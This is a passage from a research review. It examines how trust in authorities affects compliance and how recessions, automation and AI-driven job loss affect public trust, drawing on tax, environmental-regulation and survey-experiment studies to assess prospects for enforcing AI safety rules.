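Trust and power also partly substituted for each other, so trust added less when the authority was already powerful. Kirchler and colleagues had built this relationship into their framework, and the finding gives some support to the idea that a regulator able to watch a dozen companies closely can get them to comply without their trust. But the tax office was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by promising to be honest. They also learned from the scenarios how trustworthy the office was, whereas real taxpayers have to judge this for themselves.

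In *Perceptions of trust and power are associated with tax compliance*, Kogler, Olsen and colleagues (2023) tried to look beyond stated intentions. They used the same data to give each country a trust score and a power score, then compared the scores with estimates of the shadow economy, meaning work and trade hidden from the authorities. Countries with higher scores had smaller shadow economies and less corruption. But the 44 countries differ in many other ways, and corruption gives people good reason to distrust a tax office, so misconduct may be causing the distrust.

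Tax offices have also run experiments on real tax payments, sending different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers and recording who pays. In *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) combined around 70 of these trials and estimate that a plain reminder raises the probability of compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Only about a quarter of the taxpayers studied complied to begin with. A letter that appeals to tax morale, such as honesty or civic duty, raises compliance 1.4 points more than a plain reminder does, and a letter that mentions audits or penalties raises it 3.2 points more than a plain reminder.

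By this estimate, threats increase compliance more than twice as much as moral appeals do, and even simple reminders increase it more than moral appeals. The estimate for moral appeals is also rather fragile. The 2020 version of *Nudging for Tax Compliance* drew on 45 trials and found that such appeals did no better on average than neutral letters.

Letters are still a weak test of legitimacy. A paragraph about schools and hospitals reminds people what they already think of the government but is unlikely to change their minds. People who feel a strong duty to pay have probably paid already, so the letter won't change their behavior. The trials measure what a tax office can gain in a few months by changing its wording. That gain could be tiny even in a country where decades of trust keep most people honest.

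An early experiment in Minnesota is more instructive about companies, although it studied individuals. In 1994 the state's revenue department sent one of two moral appeals to large groups of taxpayers and no letter to a control group. In *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001) compared the changes in reported income from the year before and found little overall effect, though the letters seemed to influence some groups of taxpayers.

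The state told another random sample of taxpayers in advance that it would closely examine their returns. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) reports that the warning worked best on people whose kind of income gave them more chances to cheat. But high-income taxpayers who received the warning reported much less than similar taxpayers who did not. Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers saw an audit as a negotiation and started low because they expected the final figure to be a compromise.

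An AI developer has better lawyers than almost any taxpayer in Minnesota. If told that a regulator was about to examine its safety tests, it might likewise adopt a narrow reading of its duties as a starting point for negotiation. A higher chance of inspection would then have less effect than deterrence theory predicts, unless inspectors could distinguish this negotiating position from an honest report.

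### What moves companies

A company's compliance depends on its budgets, procedures and managers' ambitions, as well as on whether its people see the regulator as legitimate. There is no meta-analysis of these beliefs within companies, as there is for individuals. The evidence consists of surveys of managers, interviews and inspection records, mainly from environmental and competition law.

To study why American firms obey environmental rules, Neil Gunningham, Dorothy Thornton and Robert Kagan asked 233 firms whether they had heard about a particular severe penalty against another company in their industry (*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, 2005). Only 42 percent could identify that case, but 89 percent could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 percent had done something about their own compliance after hearing of one. Most of the firms were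 already complying, and news of a penalty mainly reassured them that complying wasn't foolish and reminded them to check their procedures.

That sense of reassurance is close to Levi's condition that others must obey too. A firm that has spent money on pollution control wants to know that its competitors can't get away with spending nothing. But the firms reported their own motives and conduct, and few managers will tell a researcher that they comply only when they are being monitored.

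For *Motivating Management* (2005), the same three authors interviewed managers at electroplating companies, which tend to be small, and at chemical companies, which are often large and well known. Ongoing inspections mattered much more to these managers than any particular fine, and mattered most to the smaller firms. Many of the chemical companies did much more than the law required. They worried about accidents and about losing their "social license", the acceptance of neighbors, customers and the wider public. Almost half of the managers also gave moral reasons for complying.

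Public disillusionment might not weaken AI rules as feared, because social license depends on the public's opinion of the company, not the company's opinion of the regulator. If people blame AI developers for lost jobs, those developers could become more anxious to look responsible, even as the same people lose trust in government.

In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law to examine whether formal systems, such as compliance manuals, training and complaint procedures, improve how a business manages compliance in practice. The systems made some difference, but managers' commitment to the values behind the law, their oversight and the resources they set aside mattered at least as much. A survey at one point in time cannot prove that commitment came first, since a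 manager whose firm already complies may find it easy to profess belief in the law. The result is still relevant to AI safety frameworks, because two developers can publish nearly identical documents and apply them very differently.

Parker's earlier *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006) describes how a dispute over legitimacy can hurt a regulator of large companies, in this case the Australian competition regulator during its campaign against price-fixing cartels. Fines big enough to deter a cartel may be bigger than a firm can pay, so the regulator also relied on moral condemnation. Many businesspeople did not agree that the conduct was so shameful, and they thought the treatment unfair. Business responded with political lobbying to rein in the regulator, not open defiance. This is a single case reconstructed largely from interviews, but it is one of the few in which a regulator's contested moral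 authority had visible consequences.

In the research closest to AI incident reporting, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency program that offered companies lighter penalties if they looked for their own violations and reported them. They found that facilities were more likely to report violations voluntarily if they had recently been inspected or faced another enforcement measure.

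*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines whether companies that promise to police themselves do so, using records of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without being explicitly threatened. Those with a bad compliance record seldom followed through.

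Short and Toffel infer that a regulator can draw on a company's own sense of obligation if it keeps inspecting, and that overly crude pressure may crowd out that sense of obligation. Their data come from official records, which makes them better than survey answers. But the facilities chose whether to join, and those that volunteered without a threat may have had more conscientious managers from the start, in which case the absence of a threat had no effect. The records also do not measure what the managers thought of the agency, so "sense of obligation" is an interpretation of their behavior.

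Randomized experiments on companies are rare, but Esther Duflo and colleagues ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories had been hiring and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that dirty plants met the standard. For a random group of plants, the researchers arranged for auditors to be randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the plants polluted less. The researchers did not try to improve anyone's opinion of the regulator. The result shows that better information alone can change what companies do, though it doesn't show that legitimacy is unimportant, since the state had to be capable of running honest audits.

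*What Works?* (2016), a later review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, pooled studies of what deters corporate crime. It found weak or inconsistent effects for most single measures, such as a new law or a harsher punishment. Combinations worked better, and the reviewers saw promise in combining regular inspections with education and cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite had recommended roughly the same approach. However, most of the studies were not experiments, and regulators that combine several measures may also have more money and political support.

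### From factories to AI companies

The results for individuals apply most directly to people who use AI, and they suggest that a loss of legitimacy would lead to somewhat more rule-breaking but not a collapse in compliance. They are a poorer guide to whether an engineer would report her employer. Walters and Bolger left cooperation with the authorities out of their analysis to isolate compliance, and a whistleblower goes beyond compliance by risking her career to help a regulator. Her opinion of that regulator probably affects her decision more than a driver's opinion of the police affects whether he speeds.

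Smaller businesses that deploy AI are more like the electroplaters. They have little reputation to protect and many other worries, so they will probably care whether inspectors ever appear. A recession that cut national authorities' budgets could therefore do more harm to their compliance than one that only lowered confidence in government.

Frontier developers look more like the large chemical companies, which are well known and have a lot to lose from an accident. But social license affects only conduct that outsiders can notice. People who live near a chemical plant can smell a leak, while the public has no similar way to detect a careless safety test. Public anger might therefore improve published safety frameworks and visible safeguards much more than the internal testing on which the rules depend.

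The environmental findings also come from a mature regulatory system. The Clean Air Act was more than twenty years old when Short and Toffel's data began. Inspectors knew how to measure emissions, courts had settled many disputes about the law, and a generation of managers had worked under it. Much of the routine compliance that Gunningham and his coauthors found may have been habit. AI developers have had little time to form such habits, and regulators have no instrument that measures a model's danger the way a smokestack monitor measures sulfur dioxide. Managers' attitudes could matter more in AI because so much depends on how seriously they take vague duties, but attitudes could also matter less if competition between developers leaves managers little room to act on them.

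There are only around a dozen frontier developers, too few for researchers to reliably estimate a correlation as small as 0.14. Researchers will have to rely on case studies, in which a change of leadership at one company can outweigh every other factor.

These studies also don't directly address the worry about job losses. The surveys and experiments measure whether people who must obey an authority believe in it, but few displaced workers have duties under AI safety rules. Parker's cartel case comes closest to connecting legitimacy with politics, but the discontent in that case began with the regulated businesses, not the public. None of this research traces how a fall in public trust affects the behavior of a large company.

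## What past recessions and automation did to trust in institutions

It is easier to study whether economic harm destroys trust than whether lost trust leads to broken rules, because economic shocks hit some places much harder than others and pollsters ask the same questions in all of them. Europe's slump after 2008 let researchers compare countries in this way. Unemployment across the European Union rose from 7 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2013, but Germany's soon returned to its old level while Greece's and Spain's passed 20 percent.

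### Unemployment and trust after 2008

Trust in politics tended to fall furthest where the most people lost their jobs. That alone does not prove that unemployment caused the fall, since a badly run region might lose both jobs and trust. Algan, Guriev and colleagues (2017) tried to address this problem in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* by studying the construction industry. Building boomed before 2008 and then collapsed, so regions that depended on it lost more jobs than others, for reasons that had little to do with local trust in politicians.

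The analysis uses two-stage least squares. It first predicts each region's unemployment from construction's share of its economy. It then tests whether trust was lower where and when predicted unemployment was higher, leaving out all other differences in unemployment. By this estimate, a five-percentage-point rise in a region's unemployment lowers trust in the national parliament by 3.65 points, about a third of a standard deviation.

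All four estimates show a fall, but its size depends a lot on the model. The figure of 3.65 points allows for separate trends in northern, southern, eastern and central Europe. Without those trends, the fall is 5.7 points. An ordinary regression that includes the trends but doesn't use construction gives only 1.5 points. A model that compares 2008 with 2012 and uses each region's construction share from before the crisis gives more than 8 points.

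The method works only if construction affects trust solely through unemployment, which nobody can test directly. Algan and colleagues looked for other routes and found that people in regions with more construction did not report more corruption, and that controlling for education and migration hardly changed parallel results on voting. But regions with more construction probably also had a housing bust, which would have cost homeowners money without putting them out of work, so some of the lost trust may be due to those losses rather than to unemployment.

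In the draft paper *Crisis of Trust*, Foster and Frieden (2017) reached a similar conclusion by studying whole countries. They used more than 600,000 responses to 23 waves of the Eurobarometer, a regular EU survey that asks people whether they tend to trust their national government. In five countries that needed bailouts (Portugal, Spain, Ireland, Greece and Cyprus), the share who said they did fell from between 40 and 50 percent before the crisis to under 20 percent in 2015. In creditor countries such as Germany and Sweden, the share held steady.

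To isolate the role of unemployment, they compared each country with itself over time and removed any change that all the countries shared. Starting from 10 percent unemployment, each extra percentage point lowered the probability that a person trusted the national government by about two percentage points. Changes in median income made no detectable difference. A rise in nationalism or political extremism could not explain the collapse either, because neither had become much more common.

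Most of this lost trust must have come from people who still had jobs. Foster and Frieden estimate that an unemployed person has a 26 percent chance of trusting the government, compared with 33 percent for everyone else. If another 5 percent of the population lost their jobs and each became seven points less likely to trust the government, the national average would fall by only about a third of a point (0.05 × 7 = 0.35). Yet their model predicts a nine-point fall when unemployment rises from 10 to 15 percent. The rest would have to come largely from people who kept their jobs but saw their country doing badly.

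Giustozzi and Gangl (2021), in *Unemployment and political trust across 24 Western democracies*, found that personal unemployment lowered trust in democratic institutions in the United States and all 23 European countries they studied. Surprisingly, the effect was stronger where the welfare state was more generous. But there are too few unemployed people for their loss of trust to lower the national average much. Algan and colleagues also found that older Europeans lost more trust than younger ones, even though unemployment rose more among the young.

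A government therefore cannot protect public trust just by looking after the workers AI displaces. It would also have to persuade everyone else that the economy was not failing. But AI could displace a fair number of translators and paralegals without much effect on national trust if the rest of the economy did well.

### Parliaments lost trust, but the police did not

Unemployment does not seem to turn people against authority in general. Algan and colleagues found no reliable link between regional unemployment and trust in the police or the United Nations. They included the United Nations as a check because few people would blame it for a European recession. Trust in the courts fell as unemployment rose, but the link became too weak to distinguish from chance in the model with separate trends for each part of Europe. Foster and Frieden found that even in the bailout countries, more than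 60 percent of people still trusted the police.

The same split appears over a much longer period. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson et al., 2025) combined 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. In democracies, trust in parliaments, governments and political parties has declined in recent decades, while trust in the civil service, the legal system and the police has held steady or risen. Since 1990, trust in parliaments has fallen by about nine points on average, and trust in the police has risen by about 13. These trends span booms as well as recessions, and the figures don't show what caused them.

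An AI regulator is more like a civil service department than a parliament, because it applies rules that politicians have made. If the public sees it that way, an AI slump would damage trust in the legislators who fund and defend safety rules more than trust in the officials who enforce them. The rules would then be more likely to be repealed or neglected than openly defied.

Europe's experience is another reason to doubt this. The share of people in the bailout countries who trusted the EU fell from about 70 percent in 2004 to about 29 percent at the end of 2015. Foster and Frieden found that a rise in unemployment reduced trust in the EU about twice as much in countries that had accepted loans on condition that they cut spending. People there apparently blamed the EU for hardship they thought it had imposed. The European Commission helped run those loan programs, and it now enforces the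 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Workers might similarly come to see an AI regulator as the body that approved the systems that replaced them. Unlike the police, a new agency such as the EU's AI Office also lacks a long record of service that could help it keep people's trust.

A question about trust in the national government may partly measure approval of whoever is in office, which Easton calls specific support. Foster and Frieden argued against this interpretation because the answers closely follow people's views on how well democracy works. But those views are themselves partly judgments of results. Neither study measured whether people thought the government had a right to make rules or whether they obeyed them.

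### Robots and political withdrawal

Many jobs lost in a recession come back after it ends, but automation removes some kinds of work for good. The spread of industrial robots since the 1990s may therefore be a closer parallel to AI than a recession is. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) examines the political effects of those robots in 14 Western European countries.

People's current jobs may not show whether robots affected them, since a man who would once have worked in a car factory may now deliver parcels. Anelli and colleagues therefore used people's age, sex, education and region to estimate which jobs they would probably have held before the robots arrived. They combined the risk of automation in those jobs with the pace of robot adoption in each country. A country's own politics or economy might influence how fast its firms bought robots, so they predicted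 that pace from robot adoption elsewhere in Europe.

People more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their national government and with how democracy worked in their country. They also felt less able to influence politics, worried more about losing their jobs and were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. The exposure measure is partly based on education, so it might partly reflect the outlook of less educated voters rather than the effect of robots. The link to radical-right voting weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for people's values and occupational class.

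These voters moved toward parties that opposed free trade and European integration, rather than left-wing parties that offered redistribution. Anelli and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people asked for protection from imports even when they had read that technology caused the job losses. If voters blame foreigners for job losses caused by automation, an AI regulator may escape direct blame, but a party that wins office on that anger may have little interest in keeping the regulator's rules.

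In the United States, robots also seem to have reduced voter turnout. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compared the effects of robots and Chinese imports on turnout in federal elections between 2000 and 2016. In places that adopted more robots, turnout fell by about one percentage point for each additional robot per thousand workers. Competition from Chinese imports did not reduce turnout, although it lowered household incomes by a similar amount.

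Earlier research found that each additional robot reduced employment by about six people. Chugunova and colleagues estimate that each one also reduced turnout by about 13 votes, so the political effect again seems to extend beyond the people who lost their jobs. Survey data suggest that the nonvoters were mostly people in occupations that robots could take over.

To find out why the two shocks had different effects, the researchers showed 835 Americans a mock newspaper article about layoffs at a factory. One version blamed labor-saving technology, another blamed foreign competition, especially from China, and a third blamed a reorganization. The readers thought the consequences for workers would be about equally bad in each case, but they disagreed about whether anyone could have prevented the layoffs:

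| Who could have prevented the layoffs? | Technology | Foreign competition | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, they were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| The federal government | 6% | 21% | 3% |

Chugunova and colleagues conclude that people whose jobs are threatened by machines see less point in voting because they do not expect politicians to be able to help. The experiment shows that these beliefs differ, but not that they caused the drop in turnout. Its participants were online volunteers in 2021, aged 36 on average, so few of them could have been factory workers during the layoffs of the early 2000s. The researchers also found that political campaigns ran fewer and cheaper advertisements in regions exposed to robots, so some people may have stayed at home because campaigns made less effort to win their votes.

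If people see automation as a force of nature, they have less reason to blame the government for it, so job losses could leave intact the trust that enforcing safety rules depends on. But voters who have given up on politics will not defend a safety law when a legislature considers repealing it. This fatalism may not extend to AI. Robots spread through factories without much public argument about whether to allow them, whereas governments now publicly debate and pass laws on AI, which makes it harder for them to claim they can't control it.

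### Computers, early AI and people who gained

Technology also benefits some workers, and they tend to be content with the political system. In *Not so disruptive after all* and a later version, *Neither Left-Behind nor Superstar* (2020), Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed the same British workers over two decades and matched them with data on how much their industries invested in computers and software. As workplaces became more digital, workers with at least a middling education benefited financially. They also became more likely to vote, and more likely to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government. Robots had nearly the opposite effect on Americans, although both technologies automated work.

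Research on the political effects of AI itself is at an early stage, and its results conflict. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses European Social Survey data from 26 countries. It finds more support for the radical right among people in occupations more exposed to AI, and attributes this partly to declining political trust and partly to workers wrongly blaming migration for their difficulties. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that people in exposed occupations in Western Europe were less likely to support the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. Its explanation is that workers who expect AI to make them more productive also expect to earn more.

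The two studies may disagree partly because working in an exposed job is different from losing one. The first measures exposure by comparing AI patents with the tasks in each occupation. Its interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few of those workers can have felt any effect from the chatbots that now worry translators and paralegals. Exposed occupations also tend to be office jobs, and office workers differ from other voters in many ways. An analysis of people interviewed only once also cannot establish whether they lost trust before or after they turned to the radical right.

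Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, used job advertisements to measure local demand for workers with AI skills in the United States. Where that demand grew more, the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained vote share between 2020 and 2024 relative to other places. An increase of one standard deviation raised their share by 3.4 points. Much of the shift came from political moderates, who reported less unemployment and a better view of the economy in these places. The rest probably came from educated workers, who lean Democratic, moving in for the new jobs.

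That is a large swing for a very small change in the job market, since one standard deviation was only about 0.1 percent of vacancies. AI jobs may partly reflect other advantages of prosperous areas, though Antoniades and colleagues checked for many of these. They also measured votes, which can change without any change in trust. Most importantly, job advertisements capture the work that AI creates but miss most of the work it destroys. The study supports the same rule as the European research on unemployment, that people reward governments when the local economy does well and punish them when it does badly. On that view, AI will damage trust only if it makes the economy visibly worse for many people.

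### AI's effect on jobs so far

It has not yet done so in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

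That comes to about 5,000 layoffs a month, in a country where employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. One executive may credit AI for a cut because it is more flattering than admitting that sales are poor, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

Layoffs may also be the wrong thing to count. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired, and the report lists AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic could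 also explain part of it.

A graduate who cannot find an office job may wait tables or go back to university, and she does not count as unemployed in either case. Most of the trust research relies on the unemployment rate, which would not capture her disappointment or the lower wages and shorter hours that Liu expects to be among the first signs of automation.

AI has also created work. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above trend, which is more than all the layoffs it counts. If companies stopped building data centers, some regions could suffer the kind of construction slump Algan and colleagues studied in Europe.

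### A five-point rise in unemployment

Suppose AI raised a country's unemployment rate by five percentage points. In the United States, which has a labor force of roughly 170 million, about 8.5 million more people would be out of work, some 40 times the number of layoffs Goldman Sachs counted. Foster and Frieden's results allow a rough estimate of the effect on trust.

Their model works with odds, meaning the probability that someone trusts the government divided by the probability that she does not. Each extra point of unemployment lowers the odds by 9.3 percent, so it multiplies them by 0.907. If 30 percent of people trusted the government beforehand, the calculation is:

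- Odds before the rise: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429
- Odds after five points: 0.429 × 0.907⁵ = 0.263
- Probability after five points: 0.263 / 1.263 = 0.21

Trust would fall from 30 to 21 percent, the same drop Foster and Frieden predict if unemployment rises from 10 to 15 percent. It would fall by less than four points under Algan's main estimate, which covers trust in parliaments and compares regions.

Even the larger fall, from 30 to 21 percent, implies only a small change in compliance. It is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If legitimacy fell by as much, and if it accounts for all of the correlations that Walters and Bolger found, compliance among ordinary people would drop by about two percentage points where half of them had complied before, and by one point or less where nearly everyone had. These estimates are for individuals, not frontier developers.

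The estimate may be too high for AI. Europe's unemployment rose during a debt crisis, when governments were also cutting pensions and public services. Foster and Frieden's comparisons remove shocks common to all countries, but not everything else that went wrong in Greece or Spain at the same time. An AI slump could come while productivity and profits were rising, leaving governments more money to help people, though such help may not preserve trust. And if Americans see layoffs due to technology as inevitable, as many of Chugunova's participants did, they may blame their government less for them than Europeans blamed theirs for the debt crisis.

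It may also be too low. The European data cover about a decade, which is too short to show whether a permanent loss of jobs would erode diffuse support. AI also threatens the jobs of many educated professionals, who trusted their governments more than most before the European crisis and, on average, lost less of that trust during it. They would therefore have more trust to lose, and they include the lawyers, civil servants and engineers on whom the enforcement of AI rules depends. Trust could even decline before unemployment rises, since the mere expectation of job losses can change political attitudes, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*.

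## Survey experiments on AI job loss and trust in democracy

Survey experiments can test whether merely expecting AI to take jobs reduces trust in democracy, without the housing busts and spending cuts that complicate the study of real recessions. Researchers give randomly chosen people different texts about AI and work, then compare their answers. But participants don't actually lose anything, and they usually answer within minutes of reading.

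### Two futures for work

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) ran the most direct test in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*. They first analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, who rated whether AI mostly replaces jobs or mostly creates them. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. This leans only slightly toward job loss, since 3 is neutral.

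The interviews took place in April and May 2021 (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), before ChatGPT was released. In a 37-country survey, more people still expected AI to reduce jobs than to add them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The share of American workers who worry that technology will make their own jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

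Granulo and colleagues found that Europeans who thought AI mostly replaces workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after controlling for political, demographic and technology-related differences. But a pessimistic temperament could still explain both the belief about AI and the dissatisfaction with democracy.

They therefore ran two experiments with nationally representative samples, 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They preregistered both, filing their plans before collecting the data. Each participant read about a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. Those who read about job losses reported "greater erosion of trust in democracy" and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier version of the paper reported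 the same pattern among 400 Americans, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Whose trust, and compared with what?

The meaning of this difference is less clear. Participants had just read about a future that has not happened, so some may have been predicting that mass job losses would erode trust in democracy, not reporting that their own trust had fallen. A woman who trusts her government completely could reasonably make that prediction after reading the bleak scenario.

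The size of the effect makes this reading more plausible. ScienceBlog reports that it was "very large" by researchers' usual labels, which on one common scale means a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Foster and Frieden's model predicts that trust falls by about a fifth of a standard deviation when unemployment rises by five percentage points. If the label follows that scale, reading about a hypothetical future had about six times the effect of a severe recession. It is easier to believe that people agreed about what the scenario would lead to.

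If participants were making predictions, the experiments show that ordinary Britons and Americans find it plausible that AI job losses would damage trust in democracy, but the results are not evidence that this would happen.

The experiments also had no control group that read a neutral text or nothing at all. Suppose the job-loss group averages 4 on a five-point scale of eroded trust and the job-creation group averages 3. If people who read nothing would also have averaged 4, the job-loss text had no effect and the job-creation text raised trust. If they would have averaged 3, the job-loss text accounts for the whole difference. The experiments cannot distinguish between these cases, and only the second supports the worry that fear of AI is eroding trust.

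The measures also relate only loosely to legitimacy, even though the word is in the paper's title, and participants had no rule to obey or break.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not study the psychological mechanism. According to the University of Vienna, they believe governments could repair some of the damage by telling people that democratic choices can still shape the future of AI, but they did not test that message. Their hopeful scenario instead promised more jobs, which a government may not be able to deliver.

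### What a pessimistic speech does

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, did include a control group. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 of them read no message, and the others each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician:

- The optimistic speech promised higher productivity and new jobs, and policies to promote automation and AI.
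- The pessimistic speech warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and gains concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64 percent said they should. The table gives the change each speech produced, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates too small to distinguish from zero.

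| Speech | United States | Germany | Italy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −5.7 | −2.4* | +0.4* | −2.6 |
| Balanced | +2.8* | +0.3* | +8.5 | +4.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.3 | +2.7* | +10.8 | +6.7 |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention to about 71 percent, and people who read it were 12 percentage points more likely to give job losses as a reason. None of the speeches had a clear effect on this question in Germany, so Battiston and colleagues seem to overstate how similar the results were across the three countries.

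Demand for "intervention" is also vague. When participants chose from a list of nine policies, all three speeches slightly raised support for restraining big technology companies, even the optimistic one, which argued against slowing technology down. The list's option for stronger regulation covered privacy, data collection, face recognition and the spread of information without consent. None of the nine policies was a rule about testing dangerous models or reporting incidents, so someone could support all of them and have no opinion about the RAISE Act.

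The pessimistic speech also paired its warning that AI would hurt workers with a promise, in the next paragraph, that a politician would protect them. That may explain some of the rise in demand for intervention, because the speech offered intervention as the answer. As far as published accounts show, the bleak scenario in the Granulo experiments described only the losses. People who hear about a threat without a remedy may be more inclined to give up on politics, like the readers in Chugunova's study who considered layoffs from technology inevitable.

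### Signing a petition

Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech, to see whether the speeches would move people to act. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign one. The optimistic speech lowered that share by 3 percentage points and the balanced speech lowered it by 3.5. The pessimistic speech had no detectable effect. Most of the decline after the optimistic speech came from Americans.

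This seems to conflict with the finding that a bleak future makes people less willing to engage. But in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the optimistic speech made people less willing to sign, while the pessimistic speech had no measurable effect. Without a control group, the researchers would have seen only a gap of nearly four points between the two speeches and might have concluded that pessimism mobilizes people. The pessimistic speech did have the larger effect on demand for intervention. A neutral group is therefore essential, because researchers cannot know in advance which of two texts will cause a difference between them.

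The two studies also measured different things. Signing a petition on a topic just mentioned takes one click, while engaging with future AI developments could mean following years of policy debate. Someone might sign a petition out of anger and still consider longer engagement hopeless.

Some groups did respond to the pessimistic speech. Willingness to sign any petition rose by nearly 7 points among people over 65 and by 5 points among people outside work and education, a group that evidently includes many retirees. With so many subgroups compared, a few differences like these can arise by chance. If the differences are real, the people most ready to act on fears about AI and jobs include many who have already stopped working.

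Stated willingness was a poor guide to action. Across all the groups, about 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent signed the real one linked at the end of the survey. Having to click through to another website after a long survey would put many people off. Still, only roughly one in fifteen of those who said they would sign did so, which is a reason for caution about all studies that measure only intentions, including any future survey of whether people would obey an AI rule.

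The effect on opinions did not last either. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants a couple of months later, demand for intervention no longer differed by which speech they had read. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, which gave people other politics to think about. But other news also distracts people from worries about jobs outside of experiments. A single speech or headline probably has little long-run effect on trust or policy views. Years of repeated warnings might have more, but no experiment has tested that.

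Respondents also answered questions about their trust in government, parties, unions and technology tycoons. Battiston and colleagues focus their main results on policy preferences and petitions, but an analysis of the trust answers could show, with little extra work, whether a pessimistic message about AI lowers trust compared with no message.

### Forecasts that people shrug off

Warnings about AI can change what people want from government only if they first change what people believe. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found that such warnings often fail to change beliefs. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 American adults, some of whom read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarizes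 the results.

Taken together, the forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology. They had little effect on when people expected jobs to disappear, or on support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly by itself, perhaps because people found it more credible than a prediction for 2026. The headline of the university's summary goes too far in suggesting that people aren't worried, since the experiment shows only that forecasts add little to their worry.

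Menon and Zhang call these beliefs stubborn, while Granulo says his experiments suggest they are not fixed. The findings may conflict because participants had different tasks. Menon and Zhang asked people for their own forecasts, and people can easily doubt an expert. A participant asked to consider a future with fewer jobs can accept it for the length of a survey without believing it will happen. If the British and American participants did this, their answers about trust also apply to that imagined future.

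The forecasts in Menon and Zhang's study did not lead people to expect earlier job losses, so their unchanged support for a basic income does not show what they would want if they did. Experiments that Zhang published in 2022 partly fill this gap. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports that in those experiments, information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences.

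### Using the technology

Haslberger and his coauthors gave people experience with AI instead of information about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. All did three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

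The researchers predicted that people who saw what ChatGPT could do would fear for their jobs, resent the technology and want more protection. Instead, those who used it were no more worried about being replaced, liked AI better, and were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on its use. But they favored more generous social policy, as predicted, and placed themselves further to the left.

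Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit themselves but worried about other people. They proposed this explanation after registering their predictions, so it needs a separate test. Battiston's results are consistent with it, because the speeches changed what people wanted from politicians but not how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs. Both findings fit the European experience after 2008, when most of the decline in trust must have been among people who had kept their jobs.

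The participants in the ChatGPT experiment had already chosen to open an account, and the chatbots of 2023 could do much less of anyone's job than current ones can. A translator who now sees an AI system finish a week's work in an hour might react differently. But the study raises the possibility, awkward for regulators, that as people grow used to AI at work, they may ask the government for more help with its economic effects and fewer restrictions on the technology.

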